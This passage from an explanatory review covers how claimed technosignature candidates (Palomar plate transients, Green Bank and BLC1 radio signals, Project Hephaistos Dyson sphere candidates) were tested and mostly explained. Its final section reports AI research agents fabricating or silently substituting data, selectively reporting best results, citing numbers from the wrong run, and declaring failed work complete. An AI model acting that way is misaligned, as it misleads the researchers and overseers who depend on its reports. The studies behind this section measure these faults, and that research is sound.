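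The first pattern is a shortage of high-scoring candidates in Earth's shadow. An object about 36,000 kilometres up cannot reflect sunlight while it is in the shadow, which at that height covers a circle of sky about 9 degrees in radius, opposite the Sun. The team calculated that 0.69% of randomly placed points on the plates should fall in this circle. Among the top tenth of candidates by score, 0.31% did, or about 33 candidates instead of the expected 75.

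The other pattern the team found is that nights near above-ground US nuclear tests had higher total scores. The telescope observed on 370 nights in the study period, and 26 of them were within a day of a test. When the team assigned the test dates to nights at random, a difference this large came up 2.4% of the time.

It is good to check a classifier against something it was not trained to predict, but this check is only partly independent, because six of the classifier's 23 measurements describe the plate as a whole, including a rating of its quality. Every candidate on a plate shares these values, as well as the plate's date and its position on the sky. If good plates were more common on nights near nuclear tests, high scores would be too, whether or not there were any flashes. The team could test this by retraining the classifier without the plate measurements.

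The deficit in the shadow also does not grow steadily with the score. The second-lowest tenth of the catalogue, which the classifier's scores mark as almost entirely defects, had a statistically significant deficit too, and so did two of the tenths in between. This is hard to explain if flashes cause the deficit and the scores separate flashes from defects.

Watters, Dominé and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures*, raised broader objections to the VASCO results. One is that nobody had vetted the 107,875 candidates individually. VASCO had published a much smaller list of 5,399 after more extensive filtering. One step in that filtering compared two sets of scans and removed about 40% of the remaining candidates. The catalogue of 107,875 had not gone through this step.

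Star-like flaws may be common enough to account for the whole catalogue. In the 1980s and 1990s, researchers exposed plates to uniform light, with no stars, and developed them. Any "star" on these plates must be a flaw, so they are null data, like Kepler's inverted light curves. Watters and colleagues used the results to estimate 83 to 475 star-like flaws per Palomar plate. Across about 645 plates and two stages of copying, that makes roughly 107,000 to 612,000 flaws. The true number could be well outside this range because the experiments used different emulsions from the Palomar plates.

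The positions of the candidates also suggest flaws. In two published lists closely related to the disputed catalogue, candidates become more common towards the edges and corners of the plates, as flaws did on the laboratory plates. Real stars become less common there. On some plates the candidates form ovals or bands with straight edges.

Watters and colleagues also call the argument circular. The VASCO team uses the shadow deficit as evidence that many of the candidates are real, but interpreting the deficit as missing reflections already assumes they are real. Bruehl and colleagues come close to the same circular reasoning when they conclude that the shadow and nuclear results validate both the classifier and the phenomenon.

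Villarroel and colleagues answer that a statistical study does not need to verify each candidate. They note that physicists routinely draw conclusions from data with many false detections, and argue that contamination is a problem only if it is related to the quantity being tested. They see no reason for plate flaws to be rarer in Earth's shadow.

The principle is right, and it counters the claim that an unvetted catalogue is useless. But flaws could produce a deficit even without any such tendency, because they are unevenly distributed. In one of the lists that Watters and colleagues studied, the number of candidates per plate ranges from zero to 2,149. Very few plates cover the shadow. Doherty, using only the central part of each plate, counted 9 out of 635. If those few plates were clean, the shadow would appear to have too few candidates. The shadow tests in the April paper treat each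 candidate as independent, which greatly overstates the evidence if candidates come in clusters.

The VASCO team has a stronger answer to the finding that the shadow deficit disappears in the list of 5,399. The list is so short that a null result was to be expected even if the deficit is real. Statistical significance grows roughly with the square root of the number of candidates, so a result of 7.6 standard deviations in the full catalogue should shrink to about 1.6 in the 4,866 candidates that Watters and colleagues could use.

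They also reported that the shorter list has a smaller share of high-scoring candidates than the large catalogue, and took this to mean that it is no cleaner. That comparison uses the classifier trained on Villarroel's labels, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts those labels.

In June 2026 Watters and colleagues revised their paper, and the Publications of the Astronomical Society of Australia accepted it. The new version corrects for the uneven distribution of candidates and again finds no significant deficit in the published lists. Neither side has yet shown the result of applying this correction to all 107,875 candidates.

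### Replications that inherited the catalogue

Doherty (2026) did have the full catalogue, which the VASCO team supplied on request for *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit*. Doherty, also a co-author of the classifier paper, wrote new analysis code and got almost the same results as the original study. Candidates appeared on 15.6% of dates within one day of a nuclear test and on 10.8% of other dates, a ratio of 1.45.

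This shows that the original calculations were correct. It could not show whether the candidates were flashes because, as Doherty states in the paper, the analysis started from the finished list. That list still included any flaws that VASCO's software had mistaken for stars.

The replication also used the original test's design, which counted 2,718 calendar days even though the telescope had observed on only about 370 nights. Days without observations counted as days without a transient. The catalogue has candidates on 309 days, or roughly five in six of the observing nights, so the test mostly measured whether the telescope was observing. Watters and colleagues found that the link with nuclear tests was no longer significant once they allowed for the observing schedule. Bruehl and colleagues later partly fixed this problem by comparing only nights with observations. But their comparison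 of nightly totals, as they describe it, does not adjust for how much sky the telescope covered each night.

One of Doherty's results should have prompted a closer look. After adjusting for weather and moonlight, Doherty found 1.8 times as many candidates near nuclear tests as on other days. Leaving out candidates in Earth's shadow raised the ratio to almost 4, which Doherty took as further evidence of reflected sunlight. But only 499 of the 107,875 candidates lie in the shadow, and removing so few should hardly change the ratio, so something else probably differed between the two calculations.

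Hayes (2026), in *Independent Recovery of Vanishing Sources on POSS-I Photographic Plates*, searched the scans again with new software and found 64% of the 5,399 candidates on VASCO's shorter list. This is good evidence that most of those marks are in the scans and are not products of VASCO's software, but it doesn't rule out flaws in the plates, which would also appear in the scans.

Hayes planted artificial stars and flaws in the scans to test the software, which recovered 79% of the stars and rejected 97% of the flaws. However, the artificial flaws had unusually sharp edges, and the VASCO team expects flashes to produce sharp images too. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well the software would separate flashes from flaws.

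Hayes's search produced 2.85 million candidates, with at least one on every observing night. This exposed the weakness of the calendar-day test, because a day had a candidate whenever the telescope had observed, and only then. When Hayes compared candidates per night and adjusted for the area of sky covered, nights near nuclear tests had 1.03 times as many as other nights, with a 95% range of 0.89 to 1.18.

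This null result does not rule out the VASCO claim either, because Hayes used loose settings that let in a great many false candidates. If the list contained 36,000 real flashes, about a third of VASCO's catalogue, a doubling in the rate of flashes near nuclear tests would raise the total number of candidates by only about 1%.

Further claims now rely on these labels. *Statistically Significant Linear Alignments Among High-Confidence Transient Candidates on POSS-I Photographic Plates* (Doherty, 2026) searched for straight lines among the 36,215 candidates that scored at least 0.5. The paper says these candidates were independently scored as likely real, but the scores come from the 250 labels. It also counts aligned points as confirmed transients if they are missing from plates taken decades later, but a flaw on the first plate would also be missing from the later ones.

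### Looking for the telescope's own distortion

Plates from another telescope could provide more independent evidence. In *Searching for Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates*, Busko (2026) began with 41 plates from an observatory in Hamburg, found 70 candidates, and reduced them to 35 by eye. Like the Palomar points, they were narrower than the images of stars, so the same two explanations were possible.

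Busko then found a better test. Some telescopes distort the images of stars away from the centre of the plate into small comet shapes, an effect called coma. The distortion lines up with the centre of the plate and gets stronger towards the edge. Light that passes through the telescope should show it, but a flaw in the emulsion should not. *Fast Astronomical Transients in Archival Photographic Plates* (Busko, 2026) reports 11 transients with the expected distortion, from a search of 398 plates taken between 1934 and 1957 on a Hamburg telescope with noticeable coma.

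This is the best evidence so far that light made some of these marks, because the test does not depend on modern catalogues or image sharpness. The strongest cases are three bright points on a plate from 4 March 1951 that do not appear on another plate taken 17 minutes later. One is bright enough to show a halo, which forms when light scatters inside the emulsion.

The other cases are weaker. Three of the 11 lie in the innermost part of a plate, where coma is weakest, and they are much narrower than nearby stars. Busko judged the shapes by eye, knowing which way the distortion should point, and acknowledges that confirmation bias is a concern for the fainter ones. Watters and colleagues also note that some flaws on the laboratory plates looked like slightly distorted stars. A blind test would help. Someone could randomly rotate pictures of transients, stars and known flaws and ask inspectors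 which way each one points.

Coma also cannot show which part of the sky the light came from. If an astronomer accidentally exposed a plate to two fields, the extra stars would have the right distortion and would be missing from the next plate. Earlier searches of old plates had to rule out this fault, among others.

A very short flash would also have to be very bright to leave such a mark. The brightest of the three points from March 1951 looks like a star of magnitude 7.1 after a 12-minute exposure. A one-second flash would have had to reach about magnitude 0 to look the same, as bright as the brightest stars in the night sky. Busko does not claim to know the source, and says the result does not show that the transients reported by others are real.

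### What the original plate showed

Hambly and Blair had asked for an inspection of the original Palomar plates, and *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates* (Yang and Villarroel, 2026) reports one for the nine points from April 1950. An examiner at Caltech looked at the glass plate with a 25-power magnifier and found all nine. For these points, the inspection rules out a scanning error and the copying fault that Hambly and Blair had suggested, but not a flaw in the original emulsion.

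In a letter that Yang and Villarroel quote, the examiner wrote that the points did not look like stars, because they had sharp edges and were not elongated as the stars were. They also lay in a corner of the plate, where flaws are more common. From experience, the examiner concluded that "it is reasonable to attribute these anomalies to emulsion defects".

Yang and Villarroel accept the description but not the conclusion. They argue that the examiner compared the points with steadily shining stars and did not consider brief flashes, which should also look sharp and round. They conclude that an examiner with a microscope cannot tell a flash from a flaw by shape alone.

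They are right that the shape fits both explanations, but the examiner's opinion also rested on the location in the corner and on experience with other plates. Both make it more likely, though not certain, that the nine points are flaws.

Yang and Villarroel also examined a copy plate showing three bright points from July 1952. They found the same points in the public scans and took this as evidence against a copying fault. But according to Hambly and Blair, those scans were made from copies that all came from a single glass positive. A hole in that positive would appear in every copy, so someone still needs to inspect the original.

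A photograph of the same flash from another observatory would settle the matter, but Yang and Villarroel found no suitable plate for either date. Astronomers had the same difficulty when they searched old plates for flashes of visible light from gamma-ray bursts, which are brief, powerful explosions in distant galaxies. Watters and colleagues recount that after two decades, these astronomers had ten serious candidates and could neither prove nor exclude any. Different groups sometimes examined the same plate and disagreed. Progress came when a satellite launched in 1996 began to locate bursts quickly enough for telescopes to observe them.

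Researchers could at least train a classifier for the Palomar marks on examples whose origin nobody disputes. Plates exposed to uniform light would supply flaws that cannot be flashes. Plates taken after 1957 may contain glints from satellites with known orbits, which would show whether a real flash looks sharper than a star. The emulsions would have to match those of the 1950s as closely as possible, and flashes and flaws might still look the same.

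## Possible signs of alien technology checked with new observations

Nobody has ever confirmed an example of alien technology, so a search for it has nothing to compare its candidates with. Planet hunters can test a classifier on thousands of known planets, but someone looking for a distant transmitter has to invent the examples, and a real signal may look different. The base rate needed for the reliability formula is also unknown and may be zero.

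The list of ordinary explanations is also much harder to complete for a strange signal than for a possible planet, because the signal might come from a device or natural object that nobody has thought of. Suppose that 99% of strange signals have a cause on the list, 1% have an ordinary cause that is missing from it, and one in a million comes from alien technology. If tests rule out everything on the list, an unlisted ordinary cause is still 10,000 times as likely as alien technology.

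### Eight radio signals from 2016

In *A deep-learning search for technosignatures of 820 nearby stars*, Ma, Ng and colleagues (2023) searched more than 480 hours of recordings from the Green Bank Telescope in West Virginia for signals much narrower in frequency than those from natural sources. The signal from a distant transmitter should also drift in frequency, because the Earth's rotation and the transmitter's own motion change its speed relative to the telescope.

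Satellites and other human equipment also produce narrow signals. Two earlier searches of similar Green Bank data returned 29 million and 37 million signals. To identify this interference, astronomers point the telescope at the star and then away from it, three times over, which gives six recordings of just under five minutes each. A signal from the star should appear in the three on-target recordings and in none of the off-target ones. Interference usually reaches the telescope wherever it points, so it tends to appear in both sets.

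Interference that switches on and off can match the pattern by luck. If each recording has an even chance of containing it, a series of six will match once in 64 (2⁶) tries on average. If 1% of 29 million signals behaved this way, about 4,500 would match.

The team trained a neural network on 120,000 examples made from real recordings. They left a quarter of the examples unaltered, added artificial interference to another quarter, added an artificial alien signal to another, and added both to the last. The network learned to compress each recording into eight numbers from which it could rebuild the original. An extra penalty trained it to assign similar numbers to on-target recordings that shared a planted signal, and different numbers to the off-target ones. A random forest then used the numbers to decide whether a set of six recordings contained a signal with the right pattern.

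On fresh simulated examples, half of which contained a planted signal, the system caught 98.5% of the signals, and 99.3% of the examples it flagged did contain one. It must therefore have wrongly flagged about 0.7% of the examples without one. The team cut the real recordings into overlapping slices of frequency, and the system flagged 2.5% of the slices.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Slices searched | about 115 million |
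| Flagged by the network | 2,917,789 |
| Left after removing the frequencies with most interference and scores below 90% | 20,515 |
| Left after visual inspection | 8 |
| Seen again in May 2022 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues suggest that real interference was too varied for the network, whose training backgrounds came from only three sets of recordings. The network may also have learned traces left by planting the signals, as the lens networks probably did with simulated arcs. The 98.5% figure does not cover the visual inspection, which removed all but 8 of 20,515 signals.

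The eight signals came from the directions of five stars, 30 to 90 light years away, and date from May to December 2016. Earlier searches had covered the same stars without finding anything similar. On 21 May 2022 the team observed all five again with the same equipment, ran the same network and inspected the 72 events it flagged, none of which resembled the original eight.

This rules out little more than steady transmitters. If a transmitter is on for a fraction d of the time, a single short observation misses it with probability 1 − d. If all five stars had transmitters, the chance of missing every one would be 3% if each was on half the time and 59% if each was on a tenth of the time. A satellite that caused interference in 2016 would probably also be absent in 2022, so the result does little to distinguish interference from an occasional transmitter.

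Two of the signals in the published list, both from the direction of the star HIP 54677, have the same drift rate, lie about 12 minutes apart and differ in frequency by very nearly 4 MHz. The round frequency difference suggests human equipment, because electronic devices often produce signals at such intervals and another civilisation would have no reason to use our units. But one pair could be a coincidence, and Ma and colleagues draw no conclusion about where the signals came from.

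### How lookalikes exposed BLC1

Breakthrough Listen, the privately funded programme behind the Green Bank search, had already investigated a more famous signal, BLC1. A search without machine learning had found it in archived recordings of Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun, from the Parkes telescope in Australia. *The First Decade of Breakthrough Listen* (MacMahon and Czech, 2026) describes BLC1 as a narrow, drifting signal and the first to pass all the programme's filters.

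The team then developed more tests, including a check of whether the telescope's own electronics could have produced the signal. They also observed Proxima Centauri for another 39 hours and did not detect the signal again. As with the Green Bank signals, this did not rule out alien technology, because a transmitter may have stopped.

The decisive test was a search for similar signals, because equipment that produces one odd signal is likely to produce others of the same shape at other times or frequencies. The team found signals resembling BLC1 in recordings made while the telescope was pointing elsewhere. Proxima Centauri could not have caused those, so the team could conclude that BLC1 also had a human source without having to identify the device.

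An ordinary search discards such lookalikes because they fail the on-off test, so its filters are designed to remove the kind of evidence that counted against BLC1. The same method could help with the eight Green Bank signals, because the recordings from 2016 still exist even if the source has stopped transmitting.

MacMahon and Czech list the need for a verification framework before a signal arrives as one of the programme's main lessons. Breakthrough Listen built its framework in response to BLC1, already knowing which signal it would have to judge. This makes it easier to choose tests that favour one answer, although the lookalikes are strong evidence regardless of how the team came to look for them.

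### Seven candidates from five million stars

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star with structures that collect the star's light. These structures, now called a Dyson sphere, would warm up and glow in the infrared. Unlike a radio transmission, the glow should still be there when someone looks again.

In *Project Hephaistos*, Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024) searched for partial Dyson spheres. They combined visible-light measurements from the Gaia satellite with near-infrared data from the 2MASS survey and mid-infrared data from NASA's WISE satellite. They then compared each star with 220,745 models of stars partly covered by a sphere.

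| Step | Stars left |
|---|---|
| In all three catalogues, within about 1,000 light years | about 5 million |
| Detected by WISE at wavelengths of 12 and 22 micrometres | about 320,000 |
| Brightness fits a Dyson sphere model | 11,243 |
| Neural network sees no nebula | 5,732 |
| No sign of youth, variability, a companion star or an extended shape | 5,137 |
| Infrared signal more than 3.5 times the noise | 368 |
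| Visual inspection | 7 |

The neural network did only the fourth step. It used the WISE image around each star to classify whether the star lay in a nebula, a cloud of gas and dust that can also glow in the infrared. The team had sorted 960 images by eye to train and test the network, which classified 95% of the 144 test images correctly. It removed 5,511 stars, and people later found four nebulae that it had missed. The network never scored stars on their resemblance to Dyson spheres, so the seven candidates should not be called AI discoveries.

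The visual inspection gave reason to suspect that the seven candidates might be blends, in which light from another object merges with the star's. Of the 368 stars inspected, 328 were blends. Blending happens easily in WISE images, which blur a point of light to about 6 arcseconds across at 12 micrometres and 12 arcseconds at 22. The inspectors recognised many of the blends from sharper visible-light images, but these do not show objects that are too faint in visible light. The seven remaining stars had no visible neighbour, but they could still have had one too faint to appear in those images.

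All seven are M dwarfs, small cool stars that very rarely have enough warm dust around them to explain such a glow. Suazo and colleagues said it was premature to conclude that the glow came from Dyson spheres. They estimated that about two stars in their sample would, by chance, have a galaxy behind them that could explain it.

### Galaxies behind the stars

The first evidence for such galaxies came from radio catalogues. Ren, Garrett and Siemion (2024), in *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates*, found radio sources within 6 arcseconds of three of the seven stars (A, B and G). Only about 0.5% of M dwarfs persistently emit detectable radio waves, so the team proposed that both the radio waves and the infrared light came from distant galaxies that are faint in visible light because they are so dusty.

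They then observed candidate G with networks of linked radio telescopes (Ren, Garrett and Siemion, 2025, *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere*). The images showed three parts to the radio source. The central one was so intense for its size that it had to be the core of an active galaxy, where matter falls towards a giant black hole. It lies 5.6 arcseconds from the star, and the telescopes detected nothing at the star's position. In the WISE images, the shorter-wavelength light is centred on the star, but the light at 12 and 22 micrometres is centred on the galaxy.

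Suazo and colleagues had noticed this shift and called candidate G suspicious. They accepted the other six because their shifts were within the normal scatter for faint, distant objects. But that scatter was about 5 arcseconds, so the test could hardly detect a galaxy 1 or 3 arcseconds from a star.

Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026), in *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, repeated the comparison more carefully. They added three stars, H, I and J, which had failed the original noise limit. They calculated where each star was when WISE observed it, because the stars move (candidate A moves by about an arcsecond in 12 years). They also looked for faint neighbours in deeper images, after checking that such images showed the known galaxy near G.

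The evidence of contamination was strong for two candidates, B and C. The 12-micrometre light of B is 2.8 arcseconds from the star but only 0.5 arcseconds from a radio source. For C, it is 3.7 arcseconds from the star and 0.4 arcseconds from a faint galaxy. The evidence was suggestive for A and marginal for E, F, H and J. D and I showed no obvious sign of contamination.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) then reported in *Project Hephaistos* that far sharper infrared images from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) show a galaxy about one arcsecond from each of the stars D and E. At 15 micrometres, star D supplies only about 2% of the combined light. The galaxies' spectra have redshifts of 0.92 and 0.41, which puts them billions of light years behind the stars. A Dyson sphere at the temperature implied by the original fit would be less than 0.01 arcseconds across at the stars' distance,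 too small for JWST to separate from its star.

Candidate D had therefore passed the archival checks only because the archival images were not sharp enough. Its 12-micrometre light was slightly off-centre in the WISE images, by 0.75 ± 0.22 arcseconds towards the galaxy. Ren and colleagues had measured this shift, but it did not stand out because the ordinary M dwarfs they used for comparison typically had shifts of more than two arcseconds. Those larger shifts probably arose because most of these dwarfs are very faint at this wavelength.

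Korn, Suazo and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, had analysed the stars, with new spectra for some of them, and found normal M dwarfs with no sign of youth. This made the glow seem more mysterious, since it ruled out the dust that surrounds young stars. But the analysis could not test whether the glow came from a background galaxy, because an ordinary star with a galaxy behind it would give the same result.

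### How many alignments to expect

A galaxy directly behind any particular star would be a remarkable coincidence, but a search through millions of stars will find some. The expected number of alignments is the number of stars, N, times the density of suitable galaxies on the sky, n, times the area around each star in which a galaxy would go unnoticed:

expected alignments = N × n × πr²

Suazo and colleagues counted about 15,000 galaxies of the right colour and brightness per steradian, which is about one-thirteenth of the sky. At that density, each star has a chance of about 1.1 in 100,000 of having such a galaxy within 3.25 arcseconds.

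| Stars searched | Expected alignments | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000011 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 200,000 | 2.2 | 89% |
| 5,000,000 | 55 | practically 100% |

The estimate of two came from the third row. Suazo and colleagues used 200,000 stars because WISE had clearly detected roughly that many of theirs at both 12 and 22 micrometres. That starting number is probably too small. Most M dwarfs are so faint at these wavelengths that when Ren and colleagues required even a weak WISE detection in both, they lost 99% of their comparison stars. A galaxy behind such a faint star provides the missing light, which puts the star in the group of 200,000. The calculation should therefore start from all 5 million stars, which gives 55 alignments. The later steps would remove many of these, but only seven had to remain to account for all the candidates.

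The numbers in the middle column also depend on the radius, because the area grows with its square. The galaxies near C and G are both more than 3.25 arcseconds from their stars. A radius of 5.7 arcseconds, large enough to include the galaxy near G, would triple every number in that column.

The critics also made a conversion error. In their 2024 paper, Ren and colleagues argued that hot dust-obscured galaxies, a rare type, could account for all seven candidates. There is about one per 31 square degrees, which they converted to nine millionths per square arcsecond. The correct unit is the square *arcminute*, so their figure was 3,600 times too high. With the right conversion, only one or two of the 5 million stars would be expected to have such a galaxy within 6 arcseconds. A more detailed estimate by Blain in the same year still found enough of these galaxies for all seven candidates. The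 explanation also does not depend on this type alone. JWST showed that the galaxy near D is probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, but the one near E is a dusty galaxy that is rapidly forming stars.

### Explained, not seen again or unexplained

An anomaly is *explained* when someone has evidence that a particular ordinary cause operated in that case. It is *not seen again* when a new observation should have detected a persisting signal but did not. It is *unexplained* when the signal persists, or at least remains in the data, and no proposed cause has enough evidence.

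| Case | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| BLC1 | Similar signals when the telescope pointed elsewhere | Explained |
| Candidates D, E and G | Sharp images of a galaxy beside the star | Explained |
| Candidates B and C | Infrared light centred on another source | Very probably explained |
| Candidate A | Radio source 1.3 arcseconds from the star | Probably explained |
| Candidates F, H, I and J | Weak or conflicting signs of a neighbour | Unexplained |
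| Eight Green Bank signals | Nothing similar in May 2022 | Not seen again, cause unknown |

BLC1 belongs to two categories because nobody saw it again and researchers then used the lookalike signals to explain it. If it had only failed to reappear, it would be in the same position as the Green Bank signals. It would be wrong to call those signals "debunked" or to treat them as evidence for aliens that has survived a test.

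An explanation can also be convincing without accounting for every measurement. WISE recorded about three times as much light from candidate E at 22 micrometres as JWST's spectrum implies. Zackrisson and colleagues have not found the reason, but they suggest that the two measurements may have treated the background and the galaxy's outer parts differently. WISE had barely detected E at this wavelength, and the galaxy is plainly visible, so the mismatch is a poor reason to return to the Dyson sphere explanation.

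Another galaxy is by far the best guess for each of the four unexplained stars. JWST found one in both of the cases it examined. With only two cases, the true share could be as low as 22% at 95% confidence, but the alignment calculation independently predicts such galaxies. H, I and J are also weak candidates because their infrared signals did not meet the original noise limit.

A JWST image of each star would probably show whether a galaxy is producing the infrared. If the image showed a single point of light, the infrared could be coming from the star's immediate surroundings, but the source could still be warm dust or a galaxy too closely aligned with the star for JWST to separate the two.

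## What goes wrong in research done by AI agents

An AI research agent can make mistakes that a classifier can't, such as choosing the wrong method, writing faulty code or misexplaining the result. Since 2025 researchers have measured some of these errors, mostly outside astronomy and often in small samples. Because models change quickly, every figure should be given with its date.

### Kosmos and the random genes

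Kosmos is an agent system from the company Edison Scientific. A scientist gives it a dataset and an objective, and it runs analyses, reads papers and writes reports for up to 12 hours. An average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers, far more than anyone is likely to check.

In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested three hypotheses that Kosmos produced in radiation biology. They rebuilt each analysis and repeated it thousands of times with random genes in place of the ones Kosmos named. The random genes serve the same purpose as Kepler's null data. If they perform as well as the chosen genes, the finding is no better than noise.

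The first hypothesis was that the activity of certain DNA-repair genes before irradiation predicts how strongly a cell's p53 system, which guards against damaged DNA, will respond. Across the four cell lines in the data, the correlation was weak and negative, and 76% of random gene sets gave one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call the hypothesis refuted, but it would be fairer to call it untestable with these data. With only four cell lines, two unrelated rankings have a 1 in 12 chance of matching perfectly or being perfectly reversed, so no correlation could have been convincing.

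Kosmos also named two genes as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. About a third of random genes did at least as well as the first, OGT. The second, CDO1, had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat consider the CDO1 claim well supported, but they tested it on the same data that Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos found CDO1 by scanning thousands of genes for a strong correlation, a few dozen would have correlated this strongly by chance, just as a search of five million stars will turn up some with a galaxy behind them. Testing CDO1 on new cell lines would show whether the correlation holds.

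The last hypothesis was that a set of 12 genes predicts which prostate cancer patients relapse after treatment. The result was uncertain because the set ranked 248 patients by risk better than 98% of random gene sets did, but 37% of random sets had at least as large an effect on the estimated risk.

One success in three is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 1% to 91%. The system's makers had a larger sample. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check each one by their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had relied on. The published percentages match these counts:

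| Type of statement | Accurate | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 | 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 | 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 | 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 | 102 | 79.4% |

The synthesis statements were the least accurate, and they are often what readers remember. There were only 19 of them, so their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 34% to 80%. Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on four data analyses that each have an independent 85.5% chance of being right, all four will be right only 53% of the time.

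Both studies date from late 2025 and describe Kosmos as it was at its release. Later versions may do better or worse.

### Undisclosed data and selective reporting

Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University told a research-integrity conference that two AI agent systems made up data and "p-hacked", meaning that they ran an experiment several times and reported only the best outcome. *Science* reported this in May 2026 in a news story headed "AI Agents May Be Skilled Researchers—But Not Always Honest Ones", and Library Learning Space (2026) reprints the opening.

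The story was based on *The More You Automate, the Less You See* by Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), a study that was by then eight months old. It tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the finished paper.

The team invented a task that could not have been in the systems' training data, in which they had to classify strings of coloured symbols by a hidden rule. The team then flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test set. Even a method that has learned the rule perfectly should then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something has gone wrong.

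Five of 20 runs of The AI Scientist v2 exceeded this ceiling, one barely and three with a score of 100%. The system had used only part of the supplied data or made up a new dataset, but had not trained on the test data. The finished papers did not always mention the partial or made-up data. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs and disclosed it in neither.

News reports made the fabrication sound more deliberate than the paper does. According to NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers*, the agents fabricated results when experiments did not go as expected. In one of the Agent Laboratory runs, the reason recorded in the log for making up data was faster training or prototyping. Either way, the agents' finished paper would mislead readers about which data the score came from.

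The selective reporting happened inside the systems, which score their finished experiments and carry the best one forward. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed only the test scores. A careful researcher chooses between methods using separate validation data and looks at the test score once, at the end, so the reversal should not have affected the choice. But after it, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results 49% of the time, up from 0%. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%.

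Choosing the method with the best test score exaggerates its performance, even if each score was measured correctly. If 20 equally good methods have test scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the highest score will be almost two points too high on average.

Luo and colleagues also measured how well a language-model reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot four kinds of fault. It judged 200 cases for each kind, half of them faulty.

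| What the reviewer saw | Faults caught | Sound cases wrongly flagged | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper | 47% | 44% | 51% |
| The paper, execution logs and code | 78% | 30% | 74% |

With the paper alone, the reviewer did about as well as chance. Adding the logs and code raised the share of selective reporting it caught from 32% to 67%, because discarded experiments often appear nowhere else. But the 74% figure comes from a sample in which half the cases are faulty. If one case in ten were faulty, only about 22% of the cases the reviewer flagged would be faulty. The team also planted some of the faults by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

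The systems' makers did not dispute the findings. NDTV reports that Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called them "worth taking seriously" and noted that such systems come with warnings that humans need to oversee them. Jeff Clune, one of the makers of The AI Scientist, said its makers do not advise publishing its output as it stands.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

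Luo and colleagues tested systems running on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer agents still write papers that do not match the work they did, but most of the unsupported numbers in those papers may be mix-ups rather than inventions.

In the 2026 benchmark *Into the Unknown*, nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. A language model compared each paper with the files behind it, and only 21 of the 135 papers passed this check. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run from the one the paper described. Searching the files for a reported number would therefore miss most of these errors.

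The low pass rate depends heavily on which model grades the papers. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 of them, it passed twice as many as the first had. The pass rate of 21 in 135 is therefore a poor estimate of how many agent papers are trustworthy.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also describe two related studies. MLR-Bench, from 2025, found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases its team inspected. In InnovationEval, from 2026, agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Without this selection, little of the claimed improvement remained. Anyone who read the agents' transcripts could have seen them discuss the practice.

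An agent's statement that it has finished is also weak evidence that it has. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review, cites a study of ten models running in the coding tool Claude Code. Of 849 failed runs, 641 still ended with a message that the work was complete.

Made-up references seem to be getting rarer. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I*, Vovk and colleagues (2026) asked three tools from mid-2025 to find literature for eight research projects. About 3% of the references did not exist, and 64% cited real papers but had an error in the title, author, link or another field. A 2026 model, ChatGPT Pro 5.5, made neither kind of error, but the team tried it on only one project.

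### Right results with wrong explanations

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) studied agents whose results held up but whose explanations did not. Muons and electrons both produce flashes of light as they travel through ice, and the agents had to find a feature of the light's timing that distinguishes the two in a simulated detector. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within about a nanosecond of the first. This share is higher for muons, which produce a sharp burst at the start.

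Five Claude Opus 4.6 agents received no hints, and none settled on this measure. Three calculated something similar, the share of photons in the first 20–25% of each flash's own duration. At 10 metres from the detector, this share was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons. The agents attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper initial burst.

The agents' own data showed the opposite. Within the first nanosecond, 37% of the muon photons had arrived, but only 17% of the electron photons. Electrons produce more light in total, so a few late photons lengthen the flash and leave most of the light in its first quarter. At 25 metres the difference disappeared, with 51% for both particles. The agents' explanation gave no reason to expect this.

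Four of the 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 ended with a wrong explanation of this kind, as did three of eight runs with two other models. In another test, Eulig gave five agents a false hint. All five rejected the hint because the data contradicted it, but one then defended its choice of measure with claims that contradicted its own tables. The numbers are small, and another physicist might classify some runs differently.

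These runs would have passed a check of the final answer alone. *AI scientists produce results* (April 2026) similarly finds that agents in general can carry out a scientific workflow without reasoning scientifically.

### Agents working on astronomical data

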